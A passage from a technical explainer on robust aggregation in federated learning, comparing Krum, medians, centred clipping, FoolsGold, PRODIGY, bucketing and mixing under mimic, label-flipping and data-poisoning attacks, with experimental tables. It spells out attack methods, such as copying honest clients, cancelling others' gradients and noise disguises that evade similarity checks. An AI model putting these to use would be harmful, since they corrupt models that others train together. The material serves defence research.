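As in the earlier ten-client example, the same values fit other explanations. If all 25 clients were honest, the right answer would be 0.2, and if five of the clients at −1 were the copies, it would be 0.5.

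With many parameters, copies can give one client control of the result even when the honest clients don't form two groups. In another of the researchers' examples, each honest client sends a random list of +1s and −1s. Two such lists of length $d$ differ in about half their entries, so their squared distance is about $2d$. With 20 honest clients and five copies of one of them, Krum's total is about $26d$ for the copied client and $36d$ for any other honest client. Krum returns the list with the lowest total, which is the copied one. The coordinate-wise median matches the copied list in about 92 per cent of entries, compared with 58 per cent if all 25 clients had sent independent lists. In the researchers' simulations of this example, Krum and both medians had larger errors than the plain mean across the settings tested.

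The attackers can copy any honest client, but copying some does more damage than copying others. Karimireddy and colleagues let the attackers observe the honest updates for roughly one pass through the data and find the direction in which the updates vary most. The attackers then copy the client whose updates lie furthest along that direction. *FedSECA* (2024) keeps the same target for the rest of training, whereas the procedure in the original paper's appendix chooses again in each round.

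This choice requires knowing every honest client's updates, and even a simpler version requires the attackers to see one client's update in time to copy it. An attacker who owns a client with genuine data could avoid both requirements by registering more clients and sending the same updates from all of them. If the server weights clients by dataset size, the attacker may not even need extra clients, because a client can increase its weight by cloning its own data, as Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) point out in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*.

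### Mimic attacks on MNIST

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack with 25 clients, five of them hostile. This time the ten digits were equally common, and training lasted 600 rounds instead of 4,500, so even the best accuracies are lower than in the first test.

| Rule | Identically distributed | Split by label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.20 | 92.73 | 0.47 |
| Krum | 90.36 | 37.33 | 53.03 |
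| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80 | 64.27 | 26.53 |
| Geometric median | 92.92 | 78.93 | 13.99 |
| Centred clipping | 93.16 | 91.53 | 1.63 |

Copies did little harm when the clients' data were identically distributed, because an extra copy of a typical update is still typical. When the data were split by label, Krum lost more than half its accuracy. The exact losses are uncertain, since the researchers repeated each run only three times and the geometric median's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 9.27 points.

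The table also leaves out the accuracy on the label-split data without attackers. The first test showed that Krum and the medians can fail on such data even with no attackers, so the copies may not cause the whole difference.

Krum's score of 37.33 per cent also means that it must have followed several honest clients over the course of training. With 20 honest clients and ten digits, each client had roughly one digit, and a model trained on a single digit would score about 10 per cent. One possible explanation is that the attackers chose again in each round which client to copy, so their target changed.

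Researchers still use the attack as a standard test. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses it as one of four attacks, along with "A Little Is Enough", inner-product manipulation and reversed updates. According to *FedSECA*, the attack's severity increases as the clients' data differ more and also depends on the defence.

*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) tests five attacks, including the mimic attack. On MNIST, it reports accuracy averaged over training, four robust rules and all five attacks. With eight hostile clients, the average was 66.3 per cent for mildly skewed data (α = 3) and 17.3 per cent for strongly skewed data (α = 0.3). With two hostile clients, it was above 90 per cent in both cases. The degree of skew therefore mattered much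 more with eight hostile clients than with two, but because the averages combine all five attacks, they do not isolate the effect of copying.

### Why averaging did well, and why it is still unsafe

Five copies among 25 updates move the mean a fifth of the way from the honest mean to the copied update. In the MNIST test, this raised the copied digit's share of the mean from about 10 to 28 per cent and lowered every other digit's share from 10 to 8. The server was in effect training on a moderately imbalanced dataset that still contained all ten digits. Krum and the medians did worse than the mean because they could give the copied client far more influence.

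The mean does well here because copying limits the attackers to updates that an honest client has actually sent. For attackers with limits of this kind, the mean can be a provably good choice. Without such a limit, a single client can control the mean completely, even without seeing the other clients' updates. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) explains that a client can subtract its own last update from the change in the model to find what the others contributed. If their next updates are similar, the client can cancel them and substitute a model of its own. Honest training may undo a single substitution within a few passes through the data, but the client can repeat it.

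*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) shows that plain averaging can fail completely under one attack and outperform defences under another. Its experiments divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients with α = 0.1, and three of the clients were hostile. When the hostile clients sent the honest mean reversed and multiplied by up to 100, plain averaging reached 10 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing. When each hostile client instead reversed its own update, plain averaging reached 52.5 per cent, more than any of the six defences, which ranged from 32.9 to 49.1. All the clients used local momentum in that comparison. Without momentum, averaging fell to 10 per cent under reversed updates too.

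The researchers suggest that averaging did best in the first of those comparisons because it did not favour any particular direction, while the defences sometimes treated hostile updates as honest. Averaging had much the same advantage against copies.

Centred clipping averages updates but limits their size, which seems to offer a compromise. Karimireddy and colleagues strongly recommend it based on their experiments. But in Ergisi and colleagues' test with enlarged updates, it also dropped to about 10 per cent, even though the server first applied nearest-neighbour mixing. It may have dropped because the clipping radius, again 10, was too large for the task. A radius wide enough to preserve unusual honest updates also lets larger malicious updates through. A smaller radius would restrict attackers more, but it would also shorten the rare client's updates.

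### Trying to catch the copies

Several identical updates are suspicious, even if each one matches an honest client's. Honest clients that draw random batches hardly ever send exactly the same vector, so a server could keep only one of each set of identical updates. This would restore the copied client's normal influence. Deduplication would be less suitable if honest clients did send identical values. For example, if fifteen honest clients sent +1 and ten sent −1, the server would keep one of each, and the mean would fall from 0.2 to 0.

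Attackers can avoid a check for duplicates by making each copy slightly different. *DeFSM* (2026) tests this idea in a related problem, where clients jointly choose ten images to represent their collections. In one attack, the hostile clients start from the same list and each swaps a different image, so the server cannot remove the lists as duplicates. In another, each hostile client copies a different honest client's list and replaces half of the images with poor choices, so the hostile lists also don't form one conspicuous group.

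To catch near-copies, the server has to decide how much similarity is suspicious. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold for this purpose. For each client, the server adds up all past updates, then compares these histories by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If $c_{ij}$ is the similarity between clients $i$ and $j$, client $i$ starts with the weight

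$$w_i=1-\max_{j\ne i} c_{ij}.$$

A client that resembles no other keeps nearly its full influence, while two clients with a similarity of 0.98 each have their weight reduced to 0.02. Further rescaling pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

An honest client may resemble an attacker by chance, so FoolsGold includes a correction called pardoning. Suppose an honest client's closest match is a hostile client, with a similarity of 0.6, and the hostile client has a similarity of 0.98 with an accomplice. The server multiplies 0.6 by 0.6/0.98 to get 0.37, which raises the honest client's initial weight from 0.4 to 0.63.

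Pardoning does not protect the target of a mimic attack. If the attackers copy a client from the start, its history and theirs all have a similarity of exactly 1 with one another. The correction factor is therefore 1, and the honest client's weight falls to zero along with the copies'. The attackers no longer exaggerate the client's influence, but they can now remove an honest client of their choice from training. If they chose the client with the five rarest digits in the first MNIST test, the model would lose half the digits, although only 4 or 5 per cent of the data had been removed.

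Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold to stop attacks in which many fake clients try to make the model mistake one class for another, and it did well against them. It largely prevented such an attack on MNIST even with 990 fake clients and only ten honest ones. Unlike Multi-Krum, FoolsGold does not require users to know the number of attackers in advance. Multi-Krum performed especially badly when clients had different data, because the honest updates then varied more than the fake ones and it removed honest clients.

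The same assumption makes FoolsGold risky for honest clients with similar data. Two hospitals in one city may treat similar patients, so their updates may point in similar directions. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that honest participants with similar histories can become false positives. Comparing every pair of clients also takes a lot of computation, since 5,000 clients require about 12.5 million comparisons.

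Evidence on how often honest clients suffer is limited. Fung and colleagues varied the overlap between clients' data from none to complete, and the attacks succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time in every case. Even with overlapping data, random batches made honest clients' updates differ enough to distinguish them from the attackers'. But the attack success rate does not measure how much influence the honest clients lost. In a separate test on records of network intrusions, FoolsGold wrongly treated an honest client as an accomplice of the only attacker, and the model became worse at recognising that client's data.

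Attackers who know about FoolsGold can also disguise their similarity. Two hostile clients that want to send the same update $a$ can instead send $a+\zeta$ and $a-\zeta$, where ζ is a noise vector that cancels in the mean. If ζ is as long as $a$ and at right angles to it, the similarity between the two updates falls from 1 to 0. Fresh noise each round would partly average out of the clients' histories, but the attackers could keep reusing the same ζ.

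PRODIGY, a rule by Ergisi and colleagues, looks for two opposite signs of an attack, updates that are too far from others and updates that are too close to them. It gives each client a proximity score, which is higher when its update is closer to others. With $f$ hostile clients, this score leaves out the $f$ furthest neighbours. It also leaves out the $f-1$ nearest, so hostile clients gain less by staying close together. The server multiplies the proximity score by a dissimilarity score, which measures how much an update and its $f-1$ nearest neighbours vary relative to the length of their mean. It then discards the clients with the lowest products and takes a weighted average of the rest.

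In the CIFAR-10 test with one local step and no momentum, PRODIGY reached 55.9 per cent accuracy against "A Little Is Enough", while plain averaging and the five other defences stayed between 10 and 12.3 per cent. However, all the hostile clients in that test sent the same vector, which the dissimilarity score penalises. Attackers who sent varied updates might do better. The researchers leave the best strategy for colluding attackers to future work.

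They did not test a mimic attack, but the formulas imply that if $f$ clients sent exact copies of another client's update, the original and its copies would form a group of $f+1$ identical vectors. Each member's nearest neighbours would not vary, so every member would receive a dissimilarity score of zero, and the server would discard the honest client together with the copies.

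## Poisoned labels and honest disagreement between data sources

In label poisoning, hostile clients change some of the labels in their own data and then run the training software exactly as instructed, so they don't have to write or copy an update. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the example of a spam filter that a large organisation trains on its users' email. Any user can mark spam as legitimate, even if outsiders cannot break into the software.

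A client that changes its labels and then trains normally sends the correct update for its dataset, and the dataset may look ordinary too. Suppose some hospitals record a borderline scan as diseased, while others use a stricter standard and record it as healthy. A hostile client that relabels its borderline scans as diseased would send the same update as an honest hospital in the first group.

### Ten hospitals and one borderline scan

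Let $p$ be the probability of disease that the model assigns to such a scan. The log loss is $-\ln p$ for a client that labels the scan diseased and $-\ln(1-p)$ for one that labels it healthy. If $k$ of $n$ clients label the scan diseased, the average loss is lowest at $p=k/n$. For ten honest hospitals that split five against five, the optimum is therefore 0.5. Adding two hostile clients that label the scan diseased moves the optimum of the plain average to 7/12, or about 0.58, which raises the honest hospitals' average loss only from 0.693 to 0.707.

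Rules that follow the larger group of clients do much worse. The gradient with respect to the model's score (the log-odds of disease) is $p-1$ for the seven clients whose label is "diseased" and $p$ for the other five. The median and Krum both return $p-1$ whatever $p$ is, so training pushes $p$ towards 1. At $p=0.99$ the average loss across the honest clients is already 2.31, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. With the trimmed mean, $p$ ends at 0.625. Without the two hostile clients and their false labels, the median would have kept $p$ at 0.5.

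The server sees seven labels of 1 and five of 0 and, by the two-groups argument, cannot tell which are false. But if it knows that at most two clients are hostile, the right answer must be between 0.5 (if two of the seven are false) and 0.7 (if two of the five are false). The plain average falls inside this range, but the median is 1, which is wrong whichever clients are hostile.

### Why label attacks have a limited effect

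Let $g$ be the mean honest gradient, $\tilde g$ the mean gradient of the poisoned clients and $\delta$ the fraction of clients that are poisoned. The mean of all the updates is $(1-\delta)g+\delta\tilde g$, so its error is $\delta(\tilde g-g)$. If every poisoned gradient lies within $A$ of $g$, the error is at most $\delta A$. In the example, $\delta$ is 1/6 and $A$ is 1/2, so this bound equals the shift of 1/12.

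Attackers who write their own updates can make $A$ as large as they like, but a false label can do only so much to a classifier. In softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to $K$ classes, an example with features $a$ and label $b$ has the gradient

$$-a\left(\mathbf 1\{b=k\}-p_k\right)$$

for the parameters of class $k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{b=k\}$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. The label enters only through the indicator, so changing it alters the whole gradient by a vector of length $\sqrt2\,\|a\|$, however wrong the model is. Peng and colleagues prove that if all features are non-negative, as pixel values are, then $A$ is at most $2\sqrt K$ times the length of the longest average feature vector of any client. They prove no such limit for neural networks, but in their training runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the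 measured $A$ stayed bounded.

All this assumes a fixed list of labels. In regression, a label can be any number, and the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the gap between the prediction and the label, so one extreme label can do as much damage as an extreme update.

### When the plain mean is close to the best possible rule

Peng and colleagues analyse clients that send local momentum. They assume that the honest average loss is smooth and has a lower limit, that gradient noise has bounded variance at honest and poisoned clients alike, and that no honest client's gradient lies further than ξ from the honest mean. After long training with the mean, the average squared gradient is of the order of $\delta^2A^2$. With a robust rule whose error is at most ρ times the largest honest deviation, it is of the order of $\rho^2\xi^2$. Finally, no algorithm that lacks prior knowledge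 of who is honest can guarantee less than the order of

$$\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2).$$

The mean is therefore order-optimal, meaning that no rule can improve on its guarantee by more than a constant factor, as long as $A$ is not much larger than ξ. This condition is what "sufficiently heterogeneous" means here. For softmax regression, Peng and colleagues show that it holds if each honest client has a single class that no other honest client has, and if the poisoned clients' features are of similar size. With nine honest clients and ten classes, the proof allows $A$ to be almost eight times ξ, though the two were close in the experiments with such a split.

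The table gives the resulting error bounds in units of $\xi^2$, without constants. The FABA rule repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average of those remaining.

| Rule | 10% hostile | 20% hostile | 30% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.016 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| FABA | 0.02 | 0.25 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

These are upper bounds for the robust rules, so the theory shows that the mean is nearly as good as possible, but not that the trimmed mean is always worse. The comparison reverses when honest clients have similar data, because ξ shrinks towards zero and so does the error of a good robust rule, while the mean's error remains $\delta^2A^2$.

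### Experiments with flipped labels

Peng and colleagues trained models with nine honest clients and one poisoned client, which changed each label $b$ to $9-b$. In softmax regression on MNIST, the mean was clearly the least accurate aggregation rule when the clients had identically distributed data and the most accurate when each client had one class. The table shows the test accuracy, in per cent, of a small neural network on MNIST for different Dirichlet parameters α and shares of flipped labels. LFighter, a defence designed for label flipping, clusters the clients' gradients and discards the smaller, denser cluster.

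| α | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.05 | none | 94.7 | 93.2 | 89.8 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 85.7 | 89.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 81.1 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
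| 0.01 | 60% | 93.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

At α = 0.01, the mean did best throughout. But at α = 0.1 and 0.05, FABA and LFighter beat it by 8 to 11 points when the poisoned client flipped every label, and at α = 0.03 LFighter still led by 94.0 to 83.1. The claim that the mean is "more robust than robust aggregators" therefore holds for extreme skew or partial flipping, but not for heterogeneous data in general.

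At α = 0.05, both FABA and LFighter were more accurate under the full attack than with no attack, likely because both rules always discard a client. A client with every label flipped stands out, so the rules discard it, but without an attack they discard an honest client and lose the data that only it holds.

At α = 0.01, flipping every label lowered the mean's accuracy by 9.5 points, a drop similar to FABA's and larger than those of the other three rules. The mean still had the highest accuracy because it started higher, having kept all the honest clients' data. So most of its lead in this setting comes from including unusual honest clients rather than from resisting false labels.

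When each client held one class, the poisoned client had the only examples of its class. No honest client could teach the model that class, so even a server that identified and excluded the attacker would misclassify roughly a tenth of the test images. Part of the gap between every rule and the attack-free baseline was therefore unavoidable. MNIST is another reason for caution, since Nguyen and colleagues warn that its simple, well-separated digits can make a method look more general than it is. On CIFAR-10, however, the mean was again the best of the five rules with one class per client, and it generally stayed ahead when two or three of the ten clients were poisoned.

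### When poisoned data are as powerful as arbitrary updates

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a client can do as much harm with data as with invented gradients. They study personalised learning, in which each client $n$ has its own model $\theta_n$ and all clients share a global model $w$. Training minimises

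$$\sum_n \mathcal L_n(\theta_n)+\lambda\sum_n\|w-\theta_n\|^2 .$$

Each client fits $\theta_n$ to its data and sends the server $2\lambda(w-\theta_n)$, so $w$ ends at the average of the local models. Suppose nine honest clients have enough data to hold their one-parameter models at 0, and a hostile tenth client wants $w=1$. It needs a local model of 10, which it can get by labelling many ordinary inputs as a model with parameter 10 would. It then follows the protocol, and every message it sends is correct for its data.

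Under the general theorem, if one client could steer training to a target model by sending gradients of its choice, and those gradients converge, then it can get as close as it likes to that model by choosing a dataset instead. The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and a guarantee that any client with enough data recovers its own preferred model, whatever the others send. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this guarantee for linear and logistic regression. Deep networks generally lack it, but the argument can apply to a network's last layer if the other layers are fixed and the attacker can produce inputs with any desired internal representation.

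The disagreement with Peng and colleagues comes mainly from what clients send. In their system, a client sends one gradient of a classification loss, and the features limit its length. In the personalised system, a client sends the distance to a fully trained local model, which has no limit. With the unsquared penalty $\lambda\|w-\theta_n\|$, no report can be longer than λ, so attacks through data and attacks through gradients remain equivalent, but both are weak. FedAvg falls between the two systems, because poisoned labels can move an update further with every local step.

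Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the difference on MNIST with ten honest clients, who had 6,000 images each, and one attacker, who wanted the model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. The attacker cancelled the other clients' combined gradient by the method described earlier and pushed the model towards the target. The attack succeeded with the squared penalty but failed with the unsquared one. The researchers then turned the successful attack into a dataset of only 2,000 images, compared with the honest clients' 60,000. They generated images about which the model would be nearly undecided, rather than mislabelling ordinary digits, because labels for such images give the most information about where the boundaries between classes should lie.

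In linear regression, an attacker needs only one data point, but its features must grow in proportion to the number of clients $N$ and its label in proportion to $N^2$, so a basic outlier check could catch it. The attacker can avoid the check by spreading the attack over many normal-sized points, whose number grows as $N^2$.

Because of the equivalence, the impossibility results also apply to data poisoning. If $f$ of $n$ clients are hostile, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model will be closer to the average of the honest clients' preferred models than $f/(n-f)$ times the largest difference between any two of those models. With two hostile clients in ten, the limit is a quarter of that difference. The earlier example with optima at 8, 0 and −8 meets the limit exactly, since the best compromise was 2 away from both possible answers.

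Later results leave the comparison partly open. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) proves that leading Byzantine-robust methods protect optimally against untargeted data poisoning when the loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out poor stationary points. Peng and colleagues reply that this optimality concerns poisoned clients whose disturbance is unbounded. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that Byzantine attacks can harm generalisation, the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data, strictly more than the worst data poisoning can.

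### What more data can settle

A classic theorem shows that if an adversary can alter each example in a single dataset with probability α, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, however large the dataset. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) shows that this limit can be overcome when each example's source is known and the adversary corrupts fewer than half the sources. The error can then approach the best possible as each source supplies more examples.

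The method measures the discrepancy between every pair of sources, which is the largest difference any model can have between its average losses on the two datasets. It keeps a source only if that source is close to at least half of the others, then trains on all the sources it kept. A corrupted source that passes must be close to at least one honest source, so training on it does little harm.

With $m$ examples per source, $k$ honest sources and a corrupted fraction α, the excess loss is of the order of

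$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m}.$$

For ten sources with 10,000 examples each, where two of the sources are corrupted, this comes to 0.0055, ignoring constants and logarithms. An honest source training alone would get 0.01, so it gains from sharing even with attackers present. Adding more sources does not remove the second term if the corrupted fraction stays the same.

Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that simply pooling the data is not robust. If a fifth of the sources are corrupted, an adversary can keep the error above about 3 per cent with a probability of more than one in twenty, even if a perfect model exists and the data are unlimited. When clients have equal amounts of data, averaging their gradients amounts to training on the pool. The proof is still compatible with the result on the mean, because Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all honest sources share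 one distribution. With enough data, honest sources then become nearly identical, and in that case Peng and colleagues' bounds also favour robust rules.

Their filter fails when honest sources disagree. Suppose seven of the twelve hospitals label borderline scans diseased and five label them healthy. Each contributes many such scans, and the filter treats only hospitals with the same convention as close. Each of the seven is close to six of the other eleven, so the filter keeps it. Each of the five is close to only four, so the filter drops it. The model then predicts disease with probability 1 for these scans, and more scans make the filter more likely to make this mistake. Different inputs can also cause problems, even when sources share a labelling rule. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao showing that, in this case, a learner under attack can find a good model for each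 source but not one good model for all of them.

### Participants who gain from misreporting

The Byzantine model leaves out clients' reasons for lying. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) consider firms that train together but compete for the same customers. Each firm's reward rises with the other firms' average error and falls with its own. In the simplest version, the firms estimate a mean. Each sends the average of its own data, possibly with added noise or bias, and can later subtract its own distortion from the result.

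This game has no equilibrium with finite distortion. As long as a firm gives any weight to the shared estimate, its competitors gain by distorting their reports a little more, without making their own estimates less accurate. Self-interested firms could therefore ruin the shared model even if none of them intends to.

The researchers' remedy is to charge each client $C\|m_i-\bar m\|^2$, where $m_i$ is its message and $\bar m$ the average message, and to share the proceeds among the others. Suppose one of $N$ clients adds noise with variance $\alpha^2$. Each competitor's squared error rises by $\alpha^2/N^2$, while the client's expected net payment rises by $C\left((N-1)^2-1\right)\alpha^2/N^2$. Honesty pays if

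$$C>\frac{1}{(N-1)^2-1},$$

which is 1/80 for ten clients. If everyone is honest, each client's expected payment is zero.

That expectation treats all clients as draws from the same population, before anyone knows which ones will be unusual. Suppose nine honest clients send 0 and the tenth, also honest, sends 10. At $C=1/80$, the tenth pays 1 and the others receive 0.11 each. An honest hospital with permanently unusual patients would pay in every round, so the charge that deters liars also gives this hospital a reason to leave.

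When clients cannot exchange money, the server can instead send noisier estimates to those whose messages deviate. This works only on clients that rely on the server's estimate at least a little, because a client that ignores the estimate loses nothing when it gets noisier. Dorner and colleagues later corrected their result after an attempt to formalise the proofs with a language model exposed this missing assumption.

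The theory for multi-round training covers only added random noise, not a steady bias like the one false labels produce. Dorner and colleagues tested the payments on handwritten characters and on the sentiment of tweets, with a third of the clients free to add noise. When the charge was large enough, these clients did best by adding almost no noise. Honest clients were charged little, even though their data differed. On the handwriting task, 90 per cent of them paid less than 0.006 on average, even with the charge set higher than needed to deter noise that raised the model's loss by 0.042.

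Other clients may want to pull the model towards their own view rather than spoil it. Suppose nine hospitals call half of the borderline scans diseased and a tenth calls 70 per cent of them diseased. The average is 0.52. If the tenth hospital wants everyone to use its threshold, it can label all of its borderline scans diseased and raise the average to 0.55. The median stays at 0.5 in both cases, so the hospital gains nothing by exaggerating, but its honest opinion has no effect either. This protection is incomplete when there are many parameters, because Farhadkhani and colleagues note that the geometric median slightly rewards misreporting.

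### Which average is the right one

Even if the server knew that every client was honest, it would still have to decide how to handle conflicting labels. Suppose three large hospitals each have 1,000 borderline scans and label them diseased, while seven small hospitals each have 200 and label them healthy. The best prediction depends on whether each scan or each hospital gets equal weight. The last column adds one hostile client with 1,000 scans labelled diseased.

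| Equal weight for each | All honest | With the hostile client |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Scan | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Convention | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a cut-off of one half, the first target classifies the scans as healthy and the second classifies them as diseased, even though nobody has lied. Weighting each hospital equally corresponds to the honest average loss, while weighting each scan equally corresponds to FedAvg. Peng and colleagues and Konstantinov and colleagues both assume equal-sized datasets, which makes the two targets the same, so their theorems do not help to choose between them.

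Attackers can also exploit each choice of weighting. They can gain influence by adding fake clients if the server weights by hospital, or by inventing records if it weights by scan. Weighting by group is safe in this example only because the server assigns the newcomer to an existing convention. If the newcomer could pass as a third group, it would move the prediction from 0.50 to 0.67 by itself.

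Farhadkhani and colleagues apply the familiar worry about silencing minorities to content moderation, where honest users will always disagree about which words are abusive. They are objecting to the target, so the objection would hold even if the rule never mistook an honest client for a hostile one.

For the scans, the choice depends on why the labels conflict. If biopsies can show which patients were ill, one convention may be less accurate, and the right target is the biopsy result, not an average of the labels. If the hospitals agree on the facts but use different thresholds for labeling, biopsies can't resolve the conflict. Someone must then choose which convention the shared model follows, or give the groups separate models.

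## Making client updates more alike before combining them

Robust aggregation rules work best when honest updates are similar. When differences in clients' data make them less similar, the server can average groups of updates before applying a rule, and clients can remove random noise from the updates they send. Both steps reduce the variation that helps attackers hide, but averaging also mixes hostile updates into honest ones.

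### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server shuffles the clients in every round, divides them into groups of $s$, averages the updates within each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. In the earlier example of copying, ten honest clients send +1, ten honest clients send −1 and five hostile clients copy the +1. The mean of the honest updates is 0, but the median of all 25 updates is 1. With $s=2$ there are twelve pairs and one client left over, and any pair of a +1 and a −1 averages to 0. The median of the resulting 13 values is 0 in about 98 per cent of shuffles.

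Averaging divides the expected squared distance between two entirely honest groups by $s$. However, one hostile client is enough to contaminate a group, so the share of contaminated groups can be $s$ times the share of hostile clients. The table shows this for 25 clients, five of them hostile.

| Group size | Groups | Most groups contaminated | Share | Rounds in which this happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
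| 1 | 25 | 5 | 20% | all |
| 2 | 13 | 5 | 38% | 63% |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 36% |

With groups of three, attackers would control a majority of the averages in more than a third of rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore choose the largest group size $s$ for which $s$ times the hostile fraction stays within what the rule tolerates. A median tolerates just under a half, so it allows pairs when a fifth of the clients are hostile and groups of up to 49 when one in 100 is. Their proof for Krum covers hostile fractions below a quarter, so it allows no grouping when a fifth of the clients are hostile.

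They tested Krum with pairs anyway, along with the other rules. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on the two label-split MNIST tasks described earlier. The figures in brackets show the change from the same rule without bucketing.

| Rule, with $s=2$ | Mimic attack, balanced digits | No attack, imbalanced digits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.67 (−0.06) | 98.74 (−0.01) |
| Krum | 53.15 (+15.82) | 93.27 (+3.37) |
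| Coordinate-wise median | 78.60 (+14.33) | 95.59 (+15.23) |
| Geometric median | 91.17 (+12.24) | 97.34 (+14.74) |
| Centred clipping | 92.56 (+1.03) | 98.75 (−0.03) |

Under the mimic attack, bucketing brought the geometric median close to the plain mean, but Krum still scored far below it. In the test without an attack, the imbalanced images again inflate the scores. A model that recognised only the four most common digits would score about 94 per cent, and one that recognised five would score 97. The models trained with Krum and the coordinate-wise median may therefore still have failed to recognise at least half of the ten digits.

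Karimireddy and colleagues also recorded which clients Krum selected when attackers flipped their labels. Without bucketing, it almost always selected a hostile client. With bucketing in groups of two or three, it selected clients more evenly. In another test, with 5 hostile clients out of 53, larger groups made training converge faster, but groups of two were good enough.

The reduction in variance holds only on average over the shuffles. Suppose four honest clients send +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two of the three ways to pair them give averages of 0 and 0, but the third gives +1 and −1, which are as far apart as the original updates. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, point out that attackers can do the most damage in such rounds. Shuffling also adds randomness to training, even if every client computes its exact gradient.

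### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, including the update itself, and then applies a robust rule to the $n$ averages.

Suppose ten honest clients send +1, ten send −1 and a single hostile client sends +1. The honest mean is 0, but Krum and the median return 1. With mixing, each client at +1 averages eleven values of +1 and nine of −1, which gives 0.1. Each client at −1 averages ten of each, which gives 0. Krum and the median then return 0.1, so the squared error falls from 1 to 0.01.

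The general argument compares the neighbours of an honest client $i$ with the set $S$ of all honest clients. Both sets have $n-f$ members, so they share at least $n-2f$. The mixed update $y_i$ can therefore differ from the honest mean $\bar u_S$ only because at most $f$ hostile updates have taken the places of as many honest ones. The hostile updates among the neighbours cannot be very far away, since the total squared distance from $u_i$ to its $n-f$ nearest updates is at most its total squared distance to the honest ones. This gives

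$$\|y_i-\bar u_S\|^2\le\frac{4f}{n-f}\cdot\frac1{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\|u_j-u_i\|^2 .$$

The average squared distance between two honest updates is twice their variance. Averaging the inequality over all honest clients therefore shows that the mixed updates lie, in mean square, within $8f/(n-f)$ times the original variance of the honest mean. That figure covers both the remaining spread of the mixed updates and any shift in their centre. If the rule had a robustness coefficient κ before mixing, its new coefficient κ′ satisfies

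$$\kappa'\le\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

For Krum and the medians, the proven κ stays at 4 or more however few clients are hostile. With mixing, it shrinks with the hostile fraction and is of order $f/n$, the best possible. Mixing lowers Krum's proven κ from 6.1 to 1.2 when 2 clients in 100 are hostile, and from 6.0 to 0.06 when 1 in 1,000 is.

With larger hostile fractions, the formula guarantees no improvement. For 2 hostile clients in 10, it gives Krum a coefficient of 18 after mixing, up from 8. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites the exact condition for a guaranteed improvement, a hostile fraction below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, which is less than one ninth for any κ. Mixing may still help above that threshold, since the formula is only an upper bound.

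Finding the neighbours requires computing the distance between every pair of updates, so the number of operations grows with $dn^2$ for $n$ clients and $d$ parameters. Krum needs a similar amount of computation, while a coordinate-wise median needs only about $dn$ operations and bucketing adds almost none. Comparing every pair is manageable for 17 hospitals, which form 136 pairs, but computationally demanding for thousands of phones. Approximate search methods could reduce the work.

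### Bucketing and mixing compared

Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST with α = 0.1 and 4 hostile clients out of 17, all using momentum. They ran five attacks, including strengthened versions of "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation. The table shows each combination's accuracy, in per cent, under the attack that lowered it most. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.03 per cent.

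| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 36.10 | 70.07 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48 | 42.80 | 75.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45 | 42.80 | 79.04 |
| Geometric median | 57.86 | 39.83 | 75.27 |

(The median and the trimmed mean have the same result with bucketing because 17 clients form nine groups, and trimming four from each end leaves only the median.)

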